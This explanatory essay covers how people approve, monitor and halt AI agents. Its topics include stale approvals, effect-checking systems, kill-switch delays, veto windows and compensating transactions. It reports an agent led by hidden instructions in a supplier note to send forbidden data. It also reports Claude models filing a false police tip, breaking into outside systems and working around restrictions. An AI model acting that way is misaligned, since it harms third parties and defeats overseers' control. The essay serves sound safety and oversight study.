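| Resolved arguments | Deletion of 40 listed account numbers | Deletes the 40 on the list | Deletes 40, including two customers who have just logged in |
| Whole snapshot | The command, as long as nothing has changed | Stops | Stops |
| Resolved effect | Deletion of these 40 accounts or fewer, under the same rule | Stops and asks again | Deletes 38 |

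People probably approve whole sessions or tools so freely because it is convenient. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The study also tested ConLeash, which let people set narrower boundaries on a lasting permission. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions when it had these boundaries, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. ConLeash then allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking. Narrower permissions can evidently save people a lot of prompts, but a boundary around the deletion command would not help if the number of matching accounts grew.

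A list of account numbers is a stable reference, so it prevents the extra deletions. But the list doesn't include the reason for the deletion, so the agent still deletes the two accounts that have become active again. A whole-snapshot check prevents both mistakes but also blocks the harmless case.

To test the effect, the system compares two sets. If A is the set of approved changes and E is the set of changes the action would make now, the action may proceed when

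E ⊆ A,

meaning that every change in E is also in A. The system has to compare the accounts themselves, not just count them. If one customer logs in and one new account passes the 365-day mark, 40 accounts still match, but the reviewer has never seen one of them.

An effect check can create much less work for the reviewer than a snapshot check. Suppose that on a quieter day the deletion runs two hours after the snapshot. On average, a new account matches every 8 hours, and a harmless change, such as one of the 40 customers logging in, happens every 4 hours. By the earlier formula for relevant changes, the effect check would send the request back 22% of the time, and the snapshot check 53% of the time.

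Doing less than the reviewer approved isn't always safe. A $500 transfer between two accounts is a withdrawal and a deposit. If only the deposit fails, the withdrawal is still a subset of the approved changes, but the money is missing. Someone therefore has to specify which changes can be omitted individually, as the deletions can, and which must happen together.

### Rehearsing, approving and rechecking with EffectGuard

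EffectGuard, the system proposed in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, applies the subset test in software that sits around the agent and works with any language model. For the account deletion, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the deletion. EffectGuard makes a *dry run*, a rehearsal that works out what the command would do without doing it, and finds the 40 accounts.
2. The reviewer sees the deletion of those 40 accounts and approves that effect.
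3. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effect again. If it now covers 38 of the 40 accounts, the deletion goes ahead. If it covers 55, EffectGuard stops it.

When the request goes back to the reviewer, it would make sense to show only the 15 new accounts. The service could delete the 40 approved accounts without waiting for the second answer, using a query that deletes an account only if it is on the approved list and still has no login in the past 365 days.

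The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid proposals from real language models in four simulated domains. When approvals were tied to the session, the tool or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) led to an unsafe effect broader than the one approved. EffectGuard allowed none of these and blocked no harmless actions. Locking the snapshot also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless actions whose effects had not broadened.

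Approving resolved arguments worked well where it was possible, but it could be used in only 49.0% of cases. It also let through unsafe effects from moving pointers and default values. A pointer such as "latest" can stay the same while the contract it refers to changes, and a default value does not appear among the arguments.

The 7.8% does not measure how often stale consent happens in practice, because it depends on the tools and on how the test domains changed. Tools that accept a name or description and look up what it refers to at execution created far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that require specific targets. A company could therefore prevent many of these errors before it builds any approval system, by having its deletion tool accept account numbers instead of search terms.

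A recheck just before execution can still leave a small gap, as did the separate checks that failed in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. If another account passes the 365-day mark during that gap, the agent could delete it too, unless the database performs the recheck and deletion as one atomic operation.

### The same rule in electronic payments

European payment law has tied approvals to effects for years. When someone approves an online payment, for instance in a banking app, the bank generates an authentication code. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the person know the amount and the payee, and that the code be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*.

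The rule is awkward when nobody knows the final amount at the time of approval. A banking association raised the example of online groceries with the European Banking Authority (EBA). A customer approves a provisional total, and the shop weighs the vegetables at four in the morning, while the customer is asleep. The association argued that a second approval would add inconvenience but no security, since the customer had already agreed that the amount might vary.

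The EBA accepted only half of this. If the exact amount of a card payment is unknown in advance, the payment can go through as long as the final amount is no higher than the agreed one. If it is higher, the bank must ask the customer to authenticate the new amount or decline the payment. The 38 and the 55 accounts differ in the same way. But if the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match it and can't even be lower.

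A customer who expects to pay about €90 could approve a charge of up to €100. An agent's reviewer could leave a similar margin, for example by approving the 40 accounts and any others that have had no login for two years. A wider margin means fewer repeated requests, but the reviewer approves more accounts without seeing them.

For a batch of payments, the payment rule requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. As worded, if a supplier owed €900 and one owed €100 received each other's money, the total and the payees would still match. An approval for a group of changes should normally record each target with its value, as well as the total.

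The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the successor laws on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none.

### Holding the changes back until they match

A dry run predicts what an action will do, but the real execution may differ. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes EffectMatch, a system that examines the real changes before they become permanent. It relies on a database *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can either save together or *roll back* (cancel as if they had never happened).

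In one example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also contains a *trigger*, a rule that makes it do something extra whenever a record changes, and this one adds a notification. The agent's command does not mention the notification, and the database reports success. EffectMatch would handle the invoice as follows:

1. The user or the company's own software approves a list of permitted changes. Here, the only one is the invoice's change from "pending" to "paid".
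2. EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the current state, the version of the agent's plan and a single execution. If the state or plan has changed, it rejects the approval. Otherwise, it marks the approval as used before anything happens, so a retry or a second worker cannot use it again.
3. It checks the ways in which the command could leave lasting changes, and refuses to start unless it can observe or block each one.
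4. It runs the command in a transaction and keeps the transaction open. Both the invoice change and the notification are now visible but not yet permanent.
5. It compares these changes with the approved list. If they match, it checks the conditions once more and commits the transaction. Here the notification is not on the list, so it rolls back both changes.
6. It saves the decision, so that other programs do not continue as if the invoice had been paid.

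While the transaction is open, EffectMatch locks the tables it watches. The person has already answered by then, so the locks don't have to last through a human review. In a timing test with five changes, the whole operation took a median of 29 ms, compared with 13 ms without the check on possible routes.

EffectMatch's comparison is stricter than EffectGuard's because it also treats missing changes as a mismatch. It would catch a transfer that lacks its deposit, but it would also reject the deletion of 38 accounts if the approval listed 40. An approval is used up even if its execution fails the comparison, so each false alarm requires another review.

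### What the EffectMatch tests found

For twelve tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, the researchers worked out the correct result in advance from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. In one task, a customer who had ordered a phone and a phone case wanted to cancel whatever could still be cancelled. The phone had arrived but the case had not shipped, so the approved result was to cancel the case, refund its price of 35 and leave the phone purchase unchanged.

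The researchers then left out a change, repeated one, altered a value or changed an unrelated field. EffectMatch saved all 36 undisturbed runs and rejected all 117 wrong results, including one version of the phone order with a refund of 36. Most of these mistakes do not produce an error message, and a simpler safeguard that discards the work if a tool reports an error saved all 117 wrong results.

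Comparing results also avoids some unnecessary refusals. Of 36 runs in which the agent's software repeated a change, 27 still ended in the approved state because the repeat had no further effect. EffectMatch allowed all 27, while the simpler safeguard blocked 12 of them.

In tests on three database tasks, AgentSpec, which checks commands against rules, stopped all nine runs in which the command itself contained an unapproved change. When hidden triggers added, removed or altered data without changing the command, AgentSpec accepted all 27 wrong results, while EffectMatch rejected them all.

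Another test shows why a more careful reviewer can't solve this problem. It used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one action in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, approved eight pairs and withheld approval from 30, so it let through eight harmful actions along with eight harmless ones. A human reviewer would face the same limit, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two actions. Checking the actual changes identified the harmful action in all 38 pairs.

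The researchers also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time. The complete system stopped every fault in the table.

| Part removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the approved changes | Saved all 144 wrong results from the business and database tasks |
| Complete record of the changes | Saved an extra change in 20 of 20 runs |
| Check on where the approval came from | Accepted an approval from the wrong source in 20 of 20 runs |
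| Single-use limit | Repeated an outside effect in 20 of 20 runs |
| Link between the permit and the checked result | Used a permit for a "paid" invoice to save a "cancelled" one in 20 of 20 runs |
| Fresh check of access rights | Went ahead after someone had widened them in 20 of 20 runs |
| Saved record of a mismatch | Carried out a dependent action in 20 of 20 runs |

The cancelled invoice is another time-of-check to time-of-use error, this time inside the safeguard, because the software checked one result and saved a different one. Each fault was designed to get through when a particular part was missing, so the 100% failure rates show that no other part stops it. They don't measure how often such faults occur.

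In a larger comparison of 206 tasks, EffectMatch saved all 618 correct results and none of the 492 wrong ones. However, the researchers took the approved result for each task from an earlier clean run. The comparison therefore tests how well EffectMatch enforces a correct approved result, not whether anyone can write one for a new task, which may be the harder part in practice. The researchers wrote the approved results by hand for the twelve business tasks, and they supported only three of the 21 tasks in their database collection. Most of the others needed setup steps, business rules or other support that the researchers had not built.

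Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues apply a related rule to customer confirmations in *LEANGUARD* (2026). Their system checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A confirmation can be used only once, and only if the action's arguments, its target, the relevant state and the details on the customer's screen haven't changed since the customer confirmed. The customer can withdraw it. In simulated customer-service conversations, LeanGuard stopped 338 attempts to make changes without the customer's confirmation.

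The proofs show that LeanGuard applies its rules correctly, but they do not cover the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation. In the experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its mistakes could create confirmations the customer had not given.

### Actions nobody can rehearse or roll back

A database can delay committing a deletion while software inspects it, but an email service usually can't show what an email would do without sending it. For outside services, *Beyond Approved Actions* proposes controlling the request as tightly as the service allows and checking the result afterwards. If the result is wrong, EffectMatch can stop the next step but cannot reverse the completed one.

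In 20 runs, a simulated outside service made an extra, unapproved change. EffectMatch detected it every time and stopped the dependent work, but the change remained. Removing it would take a separate action with its own approval.

If an agent sends a payment request and the reply gets lost, the software may be unable to tell whether the payment went through. In a test of a lost reply, direct execution sent the request again and duplicated the effect in all 20 runs. EffectMatch recorded the outcome as uncertain and did not resend the request. This prevents a second payment, but someone has to find out whether the first one went through before the work can continue.

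A test with GitHub showed that checking an outside service after an action may reveal little. The researchers changed an issue on the site, read it back, and compared its title, text and other fields with the intended ones. When the title had been altered in the meantime, EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 runs. But the comparison covers only those fields at the time of the check, so it does not show who made the change or whether the original request had other effects.

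For some tools, nobody can list the possible effects in advance. A general command line can delete files, send data or install programs, depending on what the agent types. In a test of LeanGuard against attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped were refused because it could not determine the tool's effects. Refusing is safer, but an agent that needs the command line for ordinary work could do little of that work.

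Effect descriptions can also be too vague to be a useful limit. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool has a label for the kind of change it makes and a list of what it reads and writes. If the target is not known when the software analyses the call, the software uses a wildcard instead. A calendar tool that will change one meeting is therefore described as one that may change any meeting if the specific meeting has not yet been identified. If a reviewer approved that description, the subset test would let the agent change any meeting in the calendar.

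The description may also be wrong. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, note that agent applications have to trust the documentation of tools that other people wrote. They propose analysing a tool's code to determine what it does, then running the tool in a restricted environment that enforces rules on its behaviour. Without an independent check like this, a reviewer who approves an effect is relying on the tool maker's description of it.

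### Facts that are missing from the effect

An effect can stay the same when the reason for it no longer applies. In the double refund, the second payment is still $120 to the same customer for the same order, so the subset test would allow it.

The service can fix this by describing the change together with its starting point. The employee approved raising the total refunded on the order from $0 to $120. The second payment would raise it from $120 to $240, which the employee did not approve. EffectMatch's invoice example likewise specifies a change from "pending" to "paid".

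This only works if the relevant fact is part of the record the action changes. For example, the customer's promise to return the broken lamp isn't part of the refund total. EffectMatch and LeanGuard can also tie an approval to other facts about the current state, but their designers have to choose which ones. If they add every fact that might matter, almost any change cancels the approval, and the system blocks as much harmless work as a whole-snapshot check does.

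Earlier steps can matter just as much. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent save the complete invoice data, not just the totals, in a file called report.csv. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The recipient is allowed, the file does not change during the review, and the stated effect is accurate, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

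Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and describes the combined result to the reviewer. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. A reviewer who relies on its description would have no warning about the seven it missed.

### Whether people understand the effects they approve

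Effect binding can limit the agent to the effects the reviewer was shown, but it can't ensure that the reviewer understood them. At 2 s each, checking the 40 accounts would take 80 s. Checking 4,000 would take more than two hours, and most people would approve the total instead. The software could still stop the agent from acting on a 4,001st account, even though nobody had properly checked the first 4,000.

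In the tests of EffectMatch, the researchers wrote the approved results themselves, and an agent that asked the customer to confirm received a reply fixed in advance, so nobody had to decide whether to approve an effect. The main results for EffectGuard also concern what the software allowed, not what reviewers understood.

The study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made twelve decisions using one of four displays. The last two displays contained the same facts, but one also stated the combined consequence of the action and the steps before it.

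| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When an action was unsafe because of a connection across several steps, reviewers wrongly approved 7 of 30 with each display.

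Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they had reason to be alert because half of the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one bad request a month would probably do worse. The descriptions on the screen were always correct, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. The volunteers also never had to judge a request that had come back because its effect had grown. A reviewer who remembers approving 40 deletions yesterday may assume the request for 55 is the same one and approve it without looking at the new accounts.

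## Stopping or undoing actions the supervisor has not yet seen

An approval covers only the actions an agent asks about. Many agents act without asking while a person watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users often supervise this way. The supervisor sees a mistake only after the agent has made it, and by then the agent may have repeated it.

### How many actions follow a fault

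Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers. Someone has to notice, decide to stop it, and wait for the stop to take effect. The agent keeps working all the while, so

actions after the fault = action rate × (detection delay + decision delay + shutdown delay).

An agent that acts every 5 s can take seven more actions during a 35 s shutdown, even if the supervisor notices and decides instantly. The table also includes the other delays.

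| How the fault comes to light | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Actions after the fault | Actions if shutdown were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects it and orders the stop | 5 s | 0 s | 35 s | 8 | 1 |
| A supervisor sees it on the screen | 60 s | 30 s | 35 s | 25 | 18 |
| An alert arrives after half an hour | 30 min | 30 s | 35 s | 373 | 366 |
| Someone reads the log the next morning | 12 hours | 30 s | 35 s | 8,653 | 8,646 |

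A faster off switch is valuable when software detects the fault within seconds, but it makes almost no difference when the fault sits unnoticed in a log overnight.

The formula can also be used to set a speed limit. If the three delays add up to 125 s and the shop can accept five wrong refunds, the agent should issue no more than one every 25 s. A cap on the number of unchecked refunds is safer because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the delays. With a cap of ten, the agent has to stop after ten refunds until somebody checks them, however long that takes.

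The count does not measure how much harm each action does. Twenty-five wrong refunds of $40 cost $1,000, while a single command can delete a database.

### What a 35-second halt covers

OpenAI can use a system called Control Room to stop a model's output in a research job within 35 s of a halt order, according to the company's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Monitoring models read the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

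The delay of up to 35 s comes from a cache, a temporary copy of the permissions that the software consults to save time. The software can therefore keep using a permission for up to 35 s after someone withdraws it. This gives the off switch a small check-to-use window of its own, which OpenAI is trying to shorten.

OpenAI's *Control Room* measures this figure from the decision to intervene, so it excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision.

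The 35 s figure also measures model output, not its effects. Refusing further output keeps the model from choosing new actions but doesn't by itself end a program the model has already started. If the last command before the halt began copying a million files, the copying could continue after the model stopped producing output. OpenAI may have other ways to end such programs, but the 35 s figure doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover ChatGPT and other public products, for which OpenAI has separate shutdown arrangements.

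If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. This prevents a model from avoiding a stop by disabling Control Room, but it also means that one technical failure can interrupt every frontier research job at once, whatever stage each has reached.

### Faults that nobody notices for months

In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for ten weeks, so an off switch would not have helped.

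Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a police site that collects tips. The model filled in the site's tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

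| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped the case with several other unintended actions and judged their real-world impact minimal. That seems fair for this tip, though only because the spam filter caught it. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

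Searching old records doesn't guarantee quick detection either. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and in July it reported three break-ins into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January. The search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it, and Anthropic found them only in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator. A wider search then covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

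### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Detection can also fail while people are watching. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, about four times its profit for the previous year, because of a fault that its staff saw but could not stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

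Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had prepared new code for a new trading programme that started that day on the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so new orders reaching the eighth server switched it back on.

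Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the old code. The function now kept buying and selling without stopping.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
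| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, after 97 such emails; the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff search for the cause while the system keeps trading |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The unwanted orders stop |

The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. At that rate, even a perfect supervisor would have let through about 52,000 trades if the off switch took 35 seconds to work.

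The emails could have revealed the fault an hour and a half before the first bad trade. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff could see large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits that applied, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. They were trying to repair a live system they did not yet understand, and Knight had no written procedure requiring them to disconnect it first.

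A simple automatic limit would probably have prevented most of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once.

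### Halts that do not wait for a person

In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises trading firms to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such controls remove the decision delay and can make detection nearly instant.

Stock exchanges use the same idea for whole markets. In the United States, all stock trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and stops for the day if it falls 20%. A much shorter pause may have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule suspended trading in a major futures contract for 5 seconds. According to a joint report by US market regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and prices steadied when trading resumed. Because this is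 a single case, we can't tell whether prices would have kept falling without the pause.

Halts can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the rule's first day, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the pause. Three days later, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that week and blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Bad economic news came out the same week, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls.

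Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared trading halts in single stocks with similar periods in which trading continued. Prices were 50 to 115% more volatile on the first full trading day after a halt than after a similar period without one. Exchange officials had called the halts, often because of news, and the comparison may not fully account for how important the news was. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a pause reliably has a calming effect.

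Halting one part of a system also disrupts the parts that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in 471 stocks and funds a total of 1,278 times, and traders struggled to price funds when they could not trade the shares those funds held. Similarly, if an automatic rule stops the agent that updates a shop's inventory, the agent that takes orders may keep selling lamps the shop no longer has.

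AI companies have begun to halt their own tests and training jobs automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task, and only then alerts a person. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet anyway.

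If the classifier recognises the action, the number of actions after the fault falls to zero. The classifier would probably have missed the police tip, because the model was supposed to be on the web and filling in a form looks like ordinary work.

### Time to object

A *veto window* sits between asking first and acting first. The agent announces what it will do, waits for a fixed time, and goes ahead unless somebody objects. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who listed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer ignores the person. These are the levels in between that matter most here, in the wording that later researchers made standard:

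| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |

Engineers call level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*. When the supervisor is too busy to respond, the agent waits under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception.

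In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent with management by exception and manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that searched for targets. The software's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and nobody told them which they had. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, but twelve participants are too few to conclude that it is better everywhere. Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment pointed partly the other way, since software with a 30 s veto lost the least capacity to problems the operators hadn't noticed.

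Requiring consent does not guarantee that people catch mistakes. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 airline pilots fly simulated descents while following instructions from air traffic control. Each flight contained a conflict, either within the instruction or in how the autopilot would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss conflicts where the automation did more than they expected.

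Whether a veto window is long enough also depends on the queue. If every request has a 30-minute window, the reviewer from the earlier example, who clears 30 requests an hour, can clear only 15 in that time. A request with more than 15 ahead of it will pass its window before the reviewer reaches it.

| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer | Actions that run before the reviewer has answered |
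|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 min | 0.7% |
| 27 | 20 min | 22% |
| 29 | 60 min | 61% |

This rule looks like human oversight on a quiet day, but on a busy day most actions run without a human reviewing them. An agent that sends more requests gets more of them through unread, whether or not anyone intended this.

A longer window gives people more time to object, but the information behind the action gets older. If a relevant change happens every ten minutes on average, an action that runs at the end of a 30-minute window has a 95% chance of being based on facts that have changed. The system should revalidate the action when the window ends, even if nobody objects.

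### What silence should mean

A system that asks a person for a decision needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. The agent can keep waiting, switch to a safe fallback, or proceed, and each of these rules fails in different circumstances.

| Rule for silence | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay costs little and nothing is half done | Harm grows during the wait |
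| Enter a safe fallback | Someone has tested the fallback, including for many agents at once | The fallback causes harm, or an outsider can trigger it |
| Proceed | The action is easy to reverse and delay is costly | The action is irreversible, or silence means that nobody is there |

Waiting can prolong harm, even though it seems the most cautious rule. Suppose an agent finds that the shop's website is showing customers' home addresses and asks at midnight to take the page down. If the agent waits until morning for an answer, anyone can read the addresses for eight more hours.

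A fallback, such as a robotaxi's minimal risk condition, keeps an agent from waiting endlessly for help. It can still cause problems when many vehicles need help at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout. A fallback can also be a security weakness, because if an agent shuts down the shop's payments whenever it loses contact with its supervisor, an attacker can close the shop by cutting the connection.

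Letting the agent proceed when the supervisor doesn't respond is the riskiest rule if the problem that prompted the action also prevents a response. For example, a network failure might make an agent propose moving the customer database to another server and also prevent the supervisor from seeing the proposal. The agent would then move the database without review, even though the failure made review necessary.

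A rough comparison can help to choose between proceeding and waiting. If p is the chance that a reviewer would have refused, H the harm from an action the reviewer would have refused, and C the cost of delaying one the reviewer would have approved, proceeding makes sense only when

p × H < (1 − p) × C.

For the $120 refund, suppose p is 5% and a night's delay costs the shop $2 in goodwill. The expected harm is $6 and the expected saving is $1.90, so the agent should wait. For the leaking web page, suppose p is 10%, an unnecessary shutdown costs $500 in lost sales, and a night's delay does $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $50 and the expected saving is $9,000, so the agent should take the page down.

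The value of p should be the one for a request nobody has read. If the reviewer has gone home, the lack of a reply is no evidence that they agree, and it is only weak evidence even if they have opened the request.

### Holding back the last step

With *staging*, an agent does everything that is easy to reverse and holds back the step that isn't. It can write an email and leave it in the outbox, or prepare 212 refunds and put them in a batch that goes to the bank at night. A supervisor who notices a mistake in the afternoon can then remove the refunds from the batch.

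Delayed release gives people time to notice mistakes without asking them to approve each action. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send". This helps people who spot a wrong address at once, but a supervisor who reads the agent's log an hour later needs a delay of more than an hour. The delay should therefore match the time supervisors usually take to notice a mistake. Like an action in a veto window, a held action needs a fresh check before release.

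The agent can also carry out a small part of the action first. If it pays ten of the 212 lamp refunds and waits a day before paying the rest, a buyer from the wrong batch might write in to ask why they were refunded. The shop would have risked $400 instead of $8,480. This helps only if the first ten are typical and someone reads the replies.

### Undoing steps that have taken effect

A database can roll back changes before it commits them. After that, undoing them takes new actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) worked out a method for this in *Sagas*. They were concerned with long database jobs that would otherwise lock records for hours. A *saga* splits such a job into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and each one that might need undoing has a *compensating* transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system promises that one of two things will happen. Either all the steps succeed, or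 the ones already done are followed by their compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose an agent replaces a broken lamp by reserving a new one, refunding the delivery fee and booking a courier. If no courier is available, it charges the fee again and then cancels the lamp reservation. A saga can also resume from a saved point and finish the remaining steps, which may be better here if a courier will be free in the morning.

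The records stay unlocked between steps, so other people can act on a result that the saga later reverses. Another customer may have seen that the lamp was out of stock and bought one elsewhere. A compensation cancels a step's effect as far as possible but doesn't restore the world to what it was.

The snapshot an agent saves before acting can go out of date. If the stock was 12 when the agent reserved a lamp and the shop has since sold three, there are 8 left. An agent that cancels the reservation by restoring the old figure of 12 overstates the stock by three. Adding one to the current stock gives the correct figure, 9. Compensations should therefore start from the current state, not from the snapshot.

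Compensating can be expensive even when it works. Knight could not cancel its trades, so it had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short, which cost it $460 million.

Compensation mostly doesn't work for information. An agent that emails a customer's medical history to the wrong person can ask the recipient to delete it, but the person may already have read it or passed it on. A company can limit the damage from a leaked password by changing it, but this does nothing about whatever someone took while the password still worked. Anthropic corrected the record when it told the police about the false tip, but if investigators had spent those weeks looking for the person in the tip, the correction could not have given them the time back. An agent should therefore hold back messages and shared data longer than any other step.

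### When the stop itself is out of date

The decision to stop an agent is also based on outdated information. Suppose a supervisor sees an agent delete the wrong folder and orders it to stop. During the 35 s the order takes to take effect, the agent notices its mistake and starts restoring the files from a backup. The stop then interrupts the restoration, leaving half the files missing.

An outdated approval should lapse, but the same rule would be dangerous for a stop. If the agent could ignore a stop because the situation had changed, the decision would rest with the system the supervisor was trying to control. Anthropic says that in most of the unintended actions it reported in October, Claude could not complete its task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Software outside the agent should enforce the stop, as Control Room does, even if the order may be out of date.

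A badly timed stop can do less damage if the work has safe places to pause. The system could refuse new tasks at once and give the current group of steps a few seconds to finish or compensate, then stop even if the group is incomplete. For a database move, compensating might mean returning to the old copy. The supervisor also needs an immediate stop for cases such as Knight's, where each further second made things worse.

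A refusal can also go stale. An employee might reject a refund because the photographs of the broken lamp are missing, just as the customer uploads them. The agent can usually fix this by asking again, as long as it treats the refusal as applying only to the old evidence.

Restarting an agent after a long halt needs as much care as stopping it, because pending approvals may have gone stale and other people may have finished, cancelled or repeated its work by hand. If the refund agent resumes at the next name on its list, it may pay customers whom staff refunded while it was off.
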